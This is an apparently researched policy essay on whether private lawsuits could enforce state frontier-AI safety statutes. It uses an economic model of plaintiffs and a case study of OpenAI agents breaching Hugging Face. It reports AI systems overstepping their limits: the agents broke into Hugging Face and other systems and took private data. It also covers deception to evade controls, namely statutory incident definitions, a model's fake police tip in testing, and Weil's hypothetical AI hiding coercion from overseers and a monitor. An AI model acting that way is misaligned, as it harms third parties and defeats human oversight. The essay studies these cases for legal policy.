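# Who Would Sue Under a Frontier AI Private Right of Action

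## Who can enforce frontier AI statutes now, and what private claims are proposed

A private right of action in a statute lets a private person or organisation sue over a breach of that statute. Many American laws on employment, consumer credit and pollution contain one, but the main state laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, do not. California, New York and Illinois each require the largest companies that train such models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and report serious incidents. In all three states, only public officials can sue a company for failing to meet these requirements.

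If legislators also let private parties sue, those parties would choose cases for their own reasons. An AI safety nonprofit might want a court to make a company run the tests it promised. Civil rights groups are concerned with other harms, and contingency-fee lawyers, who take a share of what the client recovers and nothing if the client loses, need cases that pay. Users and rival developers could sue too. How much a private right of action would improve safety depends on whether any of them would sue over duties about catastrophic risk, or only over late reports and misleading statements, which are often easier to prove.

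The question became more pressing in the autumn of 2026, when the Trump administration backed liability instead of new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that "the best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI lead, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). President Trump has also said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. On 9 October his new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, or face unspecified consequences.

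The safety commitments the administration added are voluntary and only morally binding, so they give nobody a claim in court. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point plan on independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described the plan as a continuation of self-regulation.

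Existing liability law may not give people much of a claim either. The main US hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to a software agent acting alone. Stanciuc quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, who told Bloomberg that an agent might commit what would count as a crime if a person did it, and that "no one could be liable under current law". Legal experts also told Eastland that few precedents settle how to divide blame between the company that built a model and the business that deployed it. A more important limit here is that liability in Bessent's sense means paying for harm, while the state statutes impose duties that a developer can breach without hurting anyone.

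### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53 came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, so only California's duties are binding in December 2026.

The three texts share most of their definitions, often word for word. California's enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A *large* frontier developer also had, with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50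 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, which the statutes call a frontier AI framework. Among other things, the framework describes how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, responds when it finds them, protects unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) and handles risks from its own internal use of models. With each new model, the company must publish a transparency report that includes summaries of its risk assessments. Roughly every three months, it must also send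 state officials a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, though a statement made reasonably and in good faith does not violate this rule.

The states differ on reporting deadlines and audits. The New York State Senate's version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also sets a 72-hour deadline and requires a yearly audit by an outside firm with no financial interest in the developer.

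| Duty or sanction | Type | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the company's own safety framework | Catastrophic-risk | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Publish the framework | Disclosure | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | Disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Disclosure | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
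| Avoid materially misleading statements | Disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Undergo a yearly outside audit and publish the result | Both | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who sues for these penalties | | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

The single row that concerns only risk management gives less to enforce than it appears to, because none of the three laws sets a level of safety that a model has to reach. Each law lists ten topics and lets the company decide what to promise under them, so a developer with a vague framework has less to breach than one with a precise framework. New York's wording is slightly tougher because it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic. But an outsider with a right to sue would still be enforcing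 the company's own promises.

Both types of duty can also produce easy and hard cases. If a company's framework commits it to a particular test before every release, and the published report for a new model contains no sign of that test, a plaintiff might establish a catastrophic-risk breach largely from public documents. A misleading statement can be harder to prove. To show that a company lied about following its framework, the plaintiff has to show that the company did not follow it and then overcome the good-faith exception. The easy disclosure cases are those where a document is late or missing.

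Incident reports are also a narrower duty than the name suggests. Four kinds of event count:

- unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

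Just before the task force's October warning, Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing, as Stanciuc reported. An event like that would fall outside the list if it injured nobody, unless it also involved the last kind of deception.

Outsiders would have trouble finding out about many breaches in any case. Frameworks and transparency reports are public, with redactions for trade secrets and security, but all three states exempt incident reports and the summaries on internal use from their public-records laws. Illinois's audits will help somewhat. The auditor must state whether the developer substantially complied and describe any material deviation, and the developer must post a redacted copy of the report on its website. If the law allowed private suits, a plaintiff could use the auditor's findings as evidence.

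### Who can enforce them now

California's statute makes its civil penalty recoverable "only by the Attorney General", and Illinois's has the same restriction, worded as "exclusively". New York's statute authorises its Attorney General to sue and, like Illinois's, states that it creates no private right of action. Other agencies receive the reports, and in New York and Illinois they can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a statement of its ownership and contacts, a requirement that has little to do with safety.

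The penalties are modest for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold, and the leading developers earn far more. New York's legislature first set its penalties at $10 million and $30 million, then cut both by 90 per cent, which brought them closer to California's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explained. The penalty sections cover only large frontier developers, so a smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold must publish transparency reports and report incidents but does not face these penalties if it fails to.

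An outside group that spots a breach can therefore do little more than write to the Attorney General, as the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, did over SB 53. California may still allow some private suits. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that SB 53, unlike the other two laws, has no express disclaimer of them. The state's Unfair Competition Law lets a person who has lost money or property through an unlawful business practice seek an injunction or restitution, and a plaintiff could argue that a breach of SB 53 is such a practice. A court would first have to accept that the Attorney General's exclusive authority covers only penalties. The plaintiff would also need a financial loss, which is hard to trace to a missing risk assessment.

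California does let some employees sue over retaliation. It forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the statute to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Under the text in AGORA, once an employee shows that her report contributed to the company's action against her, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. The court may award her legal fees and order temporary relief during the case. The Illinois General Assembly wrote a similar prohibition into SB 315. It also amended the state's general Whistleblower Act, which lets employees bring their own suits, to cover good-faith reports of violations. New York's RAISE Act has no such section, so employees there depend on general employment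 law.

This is the only private claim attached to the frontier statutes, and it protects the employee's job. She has to prove that she had reasonable cause to believe she was reporting a breach or a danger, not that the company actually broke its safety framework. The case may bring facts about the company's conduct into the open, which is probably its main value for safety, but winning it does not make the company follow the framework.

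All three laws also preserve rights and remedies under other law. Someone injured by a model can still sue for negligence or over a defective product, and can try to use a breach of the safety framework as evidence of carelessness.

### Three claims that a legislature could create

People who argue for or against a private right of action often have different lawsuits in mind. For example, a developer might promise in its framework to test each new model for its ability to help build a biological weapon, then release a model without running the test.

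A legislature could let injured people sue for damages to compensate for their losses. Nobody could sue a developer for skipping a required test until someone was harmed, and the victim would then have to link the harm to the model. If the model never helped anyone build a weapon, the developer would pay nothing for skipping the test.

With statutory damages, the legislature instead fixes a sum for each violation, payable without proof of the amount of loss, and names the people who can claim it. The skipped test or a transparency report posted a week late would then be enough for a case. The value of a claim depends on how the statute counts violations. At a hypothetical $1,000 for each user, a class action for a million users would be worth $1 billion, a thousand times California's maximum penalty for one violation. A lawyer working for a share of the recovery would seriously consider such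 a claim, largely regardless of which duty the company had breached.

In a citizen suit, a form common in US environmental law, the plaintiff enforces a public duty and asks for an injunction or a penalty. For example, a nonprofit could ask a court to order a developer to run a required test. Any penalty would normally go to the government, and the plaintiff would recover at most its legal fees, so such suits attract plaintiffs who want compliance for its own sake. This claim is also the most vulnerable to a challenge over standing, the personal stake a plaintiff must show before a court will hear the case.

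### What the current proposals would do

Four proposals were in circulation by October 2026, and all of them belong mainly with the first of these claims.

The oldest proposal is the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 US Senate bill. The contents list in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* includes developer and deployer liability for harm to a business or consumer, a federal cause of action, and a title against unconscionable limits on liability. According to the committee's one-page summary, the US Attorney General, state attorneys general and private parties could sue developers. According to Drug & Device Law (2025), a blog by product-liability defence lawyers, they would need one of four grounds: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, or strict liability for a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. According to the committee's section-by-section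 summary, claimants would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause, and the bill would override state law only where the two conflict.

Failure to warn only loosely resembles a disclosure duty, because the claimant must have suffered harm that the warning would have prevented. A developer would not be liable under this bill solely for never publishing a safety framework.

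In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, published a model bill for legislators to adopt. It would make frontier developers strictly liable, meaning that plaintiffs would not have to prove fault. Private plaintiffs could sue individually or as a class within six years of discovering their injury, and attorneys general could seek civil penalties. The bill would also ban forced arbitration and liability waivers, and void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto others. Without the arbitration ban, the right to sue would be of little use to many users, because terms of service commonly send disputes to a private arbitrator and rule out class actions.

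Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a draft of her CLAIM Act on 7 October 2026. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the remedy as damages for people harmed by AI systems. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

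The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable limits on its models' ability to hack, according to Stanciuc. Prosecutors would bring the criminal cases. If the civil provisions let victims sue, as the current federal hacking law does, the likely plaintiffs are the businesses whose systems an agent broke into.

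| Proposal | Who could sue | For what | Remedy | Would it enforce safety duties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | US and state attorneys general; private parties | Harm from a defective AI system, a missing warning or a broken warranty | Liability for the harm | Only through a harm claim |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | Injured people, including classes; attorneys general | Harm from frontier AI, without proof of fault | Damages; civil penalties in public suits | No, it prices the harm |
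| CLAIM Act draft | People harmed by AI systems | Harm, even where the developer took reasonable care | Damages | No, it prices the harm |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Prosecutors; possibly hacked businesses | Hacking incidents, where the developer failed to set reasonable limits | Criminal and civil liability | Partly, for hacking ability |

The Hawley–Murphy bill comes closest to enforcing a catastrophic-risk duty, because a court would have to ask what limits were reasonable for a model able to attack computer systems. But it covers only that danger, and a case still begins with an incident. The two strict-liability proposals make it easiest for victims to recover, but they would also bring the fewest arguments about safety frameworks into court. In a negligence case, the injured person has a strong reason to find out whether the developer followed its safety framework, since a breach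 helps to prove carelessness. Under strict liability, she can win without raising the matter. Supporters could fairly answer that this doesn't matter, because a developer that expects to pay for every harm has a reason to prevent it, whatever is in its framework. The Future of Life Institute defends its bill on that ground, as an incentive to make models safe before release.

Legislators have kept enforcing safety rules separate from compensating people for harm, as Trahan's own legislation shows. In June 2026 she was also behind a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's frontier provisions closely track the three state laws. Large developers nationwide would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risk, report incidents and submit to outside audits, or face civil penalties and injunctions, according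 to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Her CLAIM Act would help private plaintiffs recover damages for harm. None of the four liability proposals focuses mainly on fixed damages for a violation without proof of harm, or on citizen suits to compel compliance.

### The European route

European law comes closer to allowing a citizen suit. The EU's Representative Actions Directive of 2020 lets bodies designated by member states, typically consumer organisations, sue a trader for infringing any EU law on a long list, if the infringement harms or may harm consumers' collective interests. They can seek an order to stop the infringement and redress such as compensation. Article 110 of the EU AI Act adds that Act to the list without excluding the chapter on general-purpose models, which requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic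 risks. On their face, these provisions would let a consumer body sue a provider for failing to carry out a risk assessment.

Article 88 of the same Act makes this doubtful, because it gives the European Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the chapter on general-purpose models. That may exclude only national regulators, leaving consumer bodies free to sue, or it may exclude everyone but the Commission. The first reading seems more natural, since Article 110 contains no exception, but a defendant would certainly argue the second. A consumer body would also have to explain how the breach affects consumers as consumers. This is simple enough for a chatbot that misleads its users. It is harder for a neglected assessment of biological risk, which endangers customers no more than anyone else, and the Directive was not written with that sort of harm in mind.

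## Theory: what each kind of plaintiff would gain from suing

Giving people a right to sue does not mean that anyone will use it. A lawsuit against a frontier developer is expensive, and a plaintiff has to expect something in return. A simple rule describes the choice. A plaintiff sues when:

*chance of winning × private payoff + strategic or mission value > expected cost*

The private payoff is the money that winning brings to whoever decides to file the case. Winning includes settling, because the vast majority of viable injury claims settle before judgment (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024). Strategic or mission value covers everything else the plaintiff wants, such as a safer model, a useful precedent, the developer's internal documents or a delay to a competitor's product.

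Contingency-fee lawyers choose cases almost entirely for the money. Suing a large company would cost a user with a $1,000 claim more than the claim is worth, so in practice these lawyers decide whether users sue at all. AI safety nonprofits and civil rights groups choose cases that fit their missions, and a civil rights group's mission is more likely to concern biased hiring software than biological weapons. A rival developer might want damages or just want to slow the other company down.

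### A worked example

All the figures in this example are assumptions. Suppose a developer posts the transparency report for a new model three weeks late, and the statute gives every user $1,000 for any breach. A class of one million users could claim $1 billion. No developer would pay that much for a late report, so suppose a successful case settles for 2 per cent of that amount, or $20 million, and the lawyers receive 25 per cent of the settlement, or $5 million.

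The lawyers might put their chance of a settlement at 30 per cent. Lateness is easy to prove, but a court could still rule that the users suffered no real injury, or send them to arbitration one by one. The expected fee is then 30 per cent of $5 million, or $1.5 million. If the case costs $1 million to run, the lawyers come out $500,000 ahead on average, so they file it, although each user would get about $15 from a settlement.

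Fairly small changes would reverse that decision. The lawyers would merely break even if the chance of a settlement fell to 20 per cent, or if the class shrank to about 667,000 people. They would therefore look for developers with very many users, which are not necessarily those with the most dangerous models. A company that sold a powerful biology model to 200 laboratories, for example, would be a poor target.

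Suppose an AI safety nonprofit asks a court to order the developer that skips a promised biological-weapons test to run it. If this case also costs $1 million and has a 30 per cent chance of success, the nonprofit, which has no money to gain, should file only if it values the court order at more than about $3.3 million. With fee-shifting, the developer pays the nonprofit's $1 million if the nonprofit wins. That cuts the nonprofit's expected cost to $700,000 and lowers the threshold to about $2.3 million.

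Fee-shifting makes a much bigger difference in easy cases. With an 80 per cent chance of winning, the nonprofit would need to value the order at $1.25 million without fee-shifting, but at only $250,000 with it. Legislators adopt fee-shifting to help public-interest plaintiffs, but it also makes easy cases more attractive relative to hard ones. An organisation with a small budget will take this into account when choosing cases, however much it cares about catastrophic risk.

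If the legislature then removes statutory damages, users can recover only the losses they can prove, and most lose no money when a report is late. Even if the class could prove an average loss of $5 and recover all of it, the lawyers' share would be $1.25 million and their expected fee $375,000, well below their costs. The lawyers would drop out, and so would nearly all the users, because they could not sue without them. Nothing changes for the nonprofit. A person or business with a large provable loss can still sue, and so can a rival that can show lost sales.

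| Plaintiff and remedy | Money if the case succeeds | Expected money at 30% | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class lawyers, $1,000 per user | $5 million | $1.5 million | $1 million | They file |
| Class lawyers, proven losses of $5 per user | $1.25 million at most | $375,000 | $1 million | They drop out |
| Nonprofit, injunction only | None | None | $1 million | It files if the order is worth over $3.3 million to it |
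| Nonprofit, injunction with fee-shifting | $1 million in legal fees | $300,000 | $1 million | It files if the order is worth over $2.3 million to it |

Fee-shifting alone would bring the class lawyers back only for strong cases. If a court would award them $1.5 million for winning a case that cost them $1 million to litigate, they would need a two-in-three chance of winning to break even.

### Why private plaintiffs may sue too often

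A case that is worth filing for the plaintiff may do more harm than good for everyone else. Landes and Posner (1974) explain one reason in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, a response to a proposal by the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler. Under that proposal, private firms would catch offenders and keep the fines, but would pay the defendant's legal costs if they lost.

In Landes and Posner's model, the chance of catching an offender, *p*, rises with the resources that enforcers spend per offence. Offences fall when either *p* or the fine, *f*, rises. New enforcers enter until no profit is left, which happens when *fA = rR*, where *A* is the number of convictions, *R* is the quantity of resources that enforcers use and *r* is the price of those resources. The average cost of a conviction then equals the fine.

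This is a problem because a sensible fine is often much larger than the harm. Suppose a breach does $100,000 of damage and officials catch one offender in ten. A fine of $1 million makes the average breach cost the offender $100,000, and the state saves the expense of pursuing the other nine. But private enforcers who keep the fine will spend more on enforcement to win the $1 million, even though legislators set the fine high to save on enforcement. Landes and Posner concluded that, for any given fine, private enforcers would catch more offenders than an ideal public agency would, at a greater total cost to society.

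The argument does not apply where catching the offender takes almost no effort. Landes and Posner noted that the best penalty is then the harm plus the cost of enforcement. They used this to explain why the law relies on private plaintiffs for accidents and broken contracts, where the victim usually knows who is responsible.

For frontier AI, this suggests that a flat penalty of $1,000 per user is badly designed. Anyone can see that a report is missing from a website, so the right penalty for a missing report is fairly small. A skipped internal test is much harder to detect, which would justify a larger penalty. A flat sum probably pays too much for finding missing documents and too little for uncovering skipped tests.

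Landes and Posner also discussed breaches that officials ignore on purpose. Legal rules nearly always forbid some conduct that legislators did not mean to stop, so officials use their judgement about when to enforce them. Police officers overlook minor traffic offences, for example, and building inspectors ignore some code violations. Under private enforcement, by contrast, "all laws would be enforced that yielded a positive expected net return". An attorney general would probably respond to a harmless one-week delay with a letter, but a lawyer with a million potential clients would have good reason to file a class action.

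They argued that when each victim has lost too little to sue, class action law in effect gives the victims' claims to the class lawyer, who can then sell them to the defendant in a settlement without the victims' consent "in any meaningful sense". They expected that if anyone could claim a penalty on a first-come, first-served basis, people would rush to file thinly supported complaints against large companies and wait for someone with investigative skills to buy them out. An enforcer with a monopoly would bring fewer cases, because it would take into account that enforcement reduces future offences. A legislature worried about a rush to court could therefore give the right to sue to a few approved organisations, as the EU does for consumer claims.

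Landes and Posner acknowledged that the argument is limited because it compares private enforcers with an ideal public agency, not a real one. Three state attorneys general may well enforce the frontier statutes too little, because they have other work to do and can win only modest penalties. Landes and Posner thought that legislatures often keep enforcement budgets small deliberately. Their example was the US tax authority, which had repeatedly failed to persuade Congress that extra spending on enforcement would more than pay for itself. But a small budget can also result from neglect, and in that case some extra private suits would be an improvement.

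### Why nobody may bring the most valuable cases

Private plaintiffs can also bring too few suits. Shavell (1997), in *The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive*, argued that the amount of litigation is generally not right for society, because people deciding whether to sue ignore the effects on others. They ignore the legal costs they impose on the defendant and the courts, which leads to too many suits. They also ignore the benefits to other people, mainly from preventing harm by making defendants more careful, which leads to too few. Since either effect can be larger, a suit's value to the plaintiff has no necessary connection to its value to the public.

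The late report and the skipped test show both errors. Suppose each case costs the plaintiff's side $1 million and the developer $2 million. If the late report harmed nobody and the developer would have filed the next one on time anyway, the suit wastes $3 million. The lawyers still bring it because they expect to make $500,000.

If a court order requiring the skipped test would remove a one-in-10,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, the order is worth $100 million to the public. A 30 per cent chance of getting it is worth $30 million, ten times the combined legal costs. But nobody receives any of that money, so the test will be done only if an organisation cares enough to pay for the case itself.

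So the total number of suits is a poor measure of whether private enforcement is working. A statute could produce too many cases about paperwork and too few about dangerous models. Advocates of private suits often argue that valuable cases now go unfiled, while opponents often argue that allowing private suits would lead to wasteful ones, and both can be right about the same bill.

### Which duties would attract suits

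Three tests help predict what private plaintiffs would sue over. First, an outsider has to be able to see the breach. Second, the case is much cheaper if a judge or jury can recognise the breach without weighing expert opinions about AI safety. Third, somebody has to make money from the suit, unless the plaintiff is suing to advance a cause. The table applies these tests to the duties in the state statutes, assuming that each user of a model could claim $1,000 for any breach.

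| Duty | Can an outsider see the breach? | Can a plaintiff prove it without expert judgement? | Does it pay at $1,000 per user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | Yes | Yes, if it is late or missing | Yes |
| Publish the result of a yearly audit (Illinois, from 2028) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Rarely, because the reports are confidential | Partly; the parties may dispute whether the event counts | Only if the incident becomes public |
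| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | No | Yes, with access to the records | Rarely, because nobody finds out |
| Avoid misleading statements | Sometimes, after a leak or an accident | Sometimes | Yes, if the falsehood is clear |
| Follow the framework: run a specific promised test | Sometimes, from the published report | Usually | Yes, if the breach is visible |
| Follow the framework: carry out a vague promise to manage a risk | Rarely | No | Probably not |

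If the sum is the same for every breach, lawyers who want money will mostly choose cases about disclosure duties, because those are easier to win and cheaper to run. Suppose a claim about a vague promise has a 15 per cent chance of producing the same $20 million settlement, and expert witnesses raise its cost to $3 million. The expected fee is $750,000, so the lawyers lose $2.25 million on average. To match the $500,000 profit on the late report, the settlement would have to reach about $93 million.

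The main exception is a specific promise to run a test, which can support a case better than a confidential incident report. Private suits would therefore put the most pressure on developers that make clear promises, and those developers might respond by making vaguer ones. A legislature could limit this by setting minimum content for frameworks.

The prediction could be wrong for several reasons. The simplest is that developers can comply with most disclosure duties very cheaply. Posting a report on time takes little more than an employee to track the deadline, and in Landes and Posner's model the number of offences falls as the expected penalty rises. After one or two expensive settlements, there might be few late reports left to sue over, and lawyers would have to abandon the statute or bring harder claims.

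Misleading statements are the most likely next target. To prove that a developer lied about following its framework, a lawyer has to prove that the developer did not follow it. A class action for money could therefore bring evidence about dangerous-capability tests into court, even though the lawyer has no particular interest in those tests. Such cases are hard, so lawyers would probably bring them after leaks, whistleblower reports and accidents.

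Outside audits would also change the calculation, because a plaintiff could rely on the auditor's findings. If those findings raised the chance of success from 15 to 30 per cent and reduced the cost from $3 million to $1 million, the framework case would be as profitable as the late-report case.

Legislators could also directly change what plaintiffs gain from suing, for example by allowing larger damages for framework breaches, or by giving developers 30 days to correct a late document before anyone can sue. Without statutory damages, the remaining suits over breaches that harmed no one would come mainly from nonprofits, which might choose to sue over catastrophic-risk duties even though those suits are difficult.

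### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, code and data, is a useful test of this reasoning. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI system had broken into its network. On 21 July OpenAI said the system was its own, according to Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026). The company had been testing the cyber capabilities of several models, including an unreleased one, without their usual safeguards.

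A monitoring tool had already alerted OpenAI on 27 June to suspicious activity by its agents, and on-call staff decided that the test could continue (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The agents also got into the systems of other third parties, including a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. They downloaded private code and data that people had stored on Hugging Face, and some of it became public (Ritti, *OpenAI agent breach strains IP rules built around human conduct*, 2026).

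If California had already attached a private right of action to SB 53, a plaintiff would still have needed to find a breach of the statute, which does not prohibit a model from hacking another company. The reporting duty is an uncertain basis for a claim. Since nobody appears to have been hurt, a plaintiff would probably have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, and that this materially increased catastrophic risk.

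Even then, an outsider could not easily tell whether OpenAI had met California's 15-day deadline. The public announcement came 24 days after the June alert, but the deadline applies to a confidential report to the state, and the parties would dispute when OpenAI discovered a reportable incident. This disclosure duty fails the first two tests in the table.

The duty to follow the framework looks more promising. A test of an unreleased model arguably counts as internal use, which the framework has to cover. A plaintiff would compare OpenAI's promises about containment and monitoring with its decisions on and after 27 June. The case could be fairly simple if OpenAI promised in the framework to stop a test after a certain kind of alert, but if it promised only appropriate controls, experts would have to argue about what was appropriate.

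**Hugging Face** would have the best claim for ordinary damages, because it could show what it spent on investigation and repairs. A breach of SB 53 could strengthen that claim. Van der Merwe et al. explain that courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the statute aims to protect victims from the kind of harm they suffered. OpenAI could reply that SB 53 is about catastrophes, not a smaller break-in.

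Hugging Face, however, began with a public demand instead of a lawsuit. According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the full record of the agents' actions and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for the platform's users to build cyber defences. The $100 million is 100 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. Publishing the record might also do more for safety than damages would, since other researchers could study what went wrong. A company that has to keep working with AI developers may gain more from a public demand than from years in court. This is a weakness of relying on victims to sue, because the business with the strongest case can have good commercial reasons not to bring it.

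**Affected users'** gains would depend heavily on the statute's wording. If it gave statutory damages to users of the developer's models, a million ChatGPT customers who had lost nothing could claim, while people whose private code the agents had taken from Hugging Face might get nothing. If it gave the money to anyone affected by the breach of SB 53, lawyers would need to identify those people and connect their losses to the breach. Data-privacy or intellectual-property law might give the people affected an easier claim.

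Lawyers can move quickly when a data breach affects many people. In November 2025, hackers obtained names, email addresses and other details of thousands of OpenAI users through the analytics company Mixpanel. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025) reported that a California resident filed a proposed class action against both companies on 1 December, seeking damages and better security. The suit relied on existing duties to protect personal information, so lawyers for any people whose personal information was exposed in the Hugging Face breach would not need a new right under SB 53 to sue.

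**A rival developer** would find it hard to prove damages. It might argue that OpenAI saved time and money by testing without proper containment, and so brought products to market sooner. But it would have to connect the skipped precautions to particular lost sales. It might still sue to delay OpenAI or to see its documents, but OpenAI could do the same in return. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), tens of thousands of other possible cases of problematic behaviour by agents had already been reported when the Hugging Face suit was filed. A developer with incidents of its own has little reason to encourage this kind of litigation.

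**A watchdog** would have no loss comparable to Hugging Face's, and would want an order changing how OpenAI tests its models. A nonprofit has already brought a case of this kind under existing law. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) and the law firm Gerstein Harrow sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

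LASST's reported claims rest on California's computer-crime statute and its Unfair Competition Law, not on SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly caused unauthorised access to Hugging Face's systems, took or used data and introduced harmful code. To show knowledge, it argues that employees or officers knew about the access or were wilfully blind to it. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI failed to rein in hundreds of agents it knew were out of control. Lotz adds that LASST objects to OpenAI switching off cyber safeguards and giving the agents tasks they could not solve as intended. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

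A California law that took effect in January 2026 helps LASST by barring defendants who developed or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. But this does not prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. The law also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and OpenAI will probably argue that the harm was to Hugging Face. LASST answers that the incident diverted its own work and resources, a claim that also matters for its standing.

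LASST is asking for an injunction against further unauthorised access and against unfair practices that threaten serious public harm. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz that he hoped an order would lead OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop models. Under the decision rule, nearly all the value of the case to LASST comes from advancing its mission. LASST also chose to challenge dangerous conduct instead of looking for a missing document, as the theory predicts for a nonprofit, although a single case cannot show how often nonprofits would make the same choice. LASST had unusually good evidence because OpenAI had published an account of the breach.

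Public officials acted before LASST did. Iowa's attorney general led 15 states in demanding information on 3 August, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). In a letter dated the next day, State Attorneys General (2026) told OpenAI to preserve its records and warned that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. Alabama followed with a subpoena later that month, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Private plaintiffs would therefore add least after a well-known incident like this one, which officials already have strong reason to investigate. They could add more after a little-publicized breach, but they would also be less likely to learn of it.

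### Could punitive damages direct victims at catastrophic risk?

Victims normally sue over the harm they suffered, not over what might have happened to everyone else. Gabriel Weil proposes a way to change this in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). No court can make a developer pay for a true catastrophe, because the damages would bankrupt the company or the disaster might leave no working courts. Weil would therefore make the developer pay for the risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse.

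His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system struggles to recruit people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its human overseers and another AI system that monitors it. Suppose 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million in ordinary damages. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion. Split among the 100 participants, that would give each another $20 million in punitive damages.

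Punitive damages would greatly increase what lawyers could earn. A 25 per cent share of the ordinary damages is $2.5 million, while the same share of the full award is about $500 million. Even a 5 per cent chance of winning the punitive part would be worth $25 million to them, enough to pay for a long dispute between experts. To win punitive damages, they would have to prove how dangerous the system was and what the developer knew. Even under strict liability, lawyers acting purely for money would therefore have a strong reason to obtain test results, safety frameworks and internal warnings.

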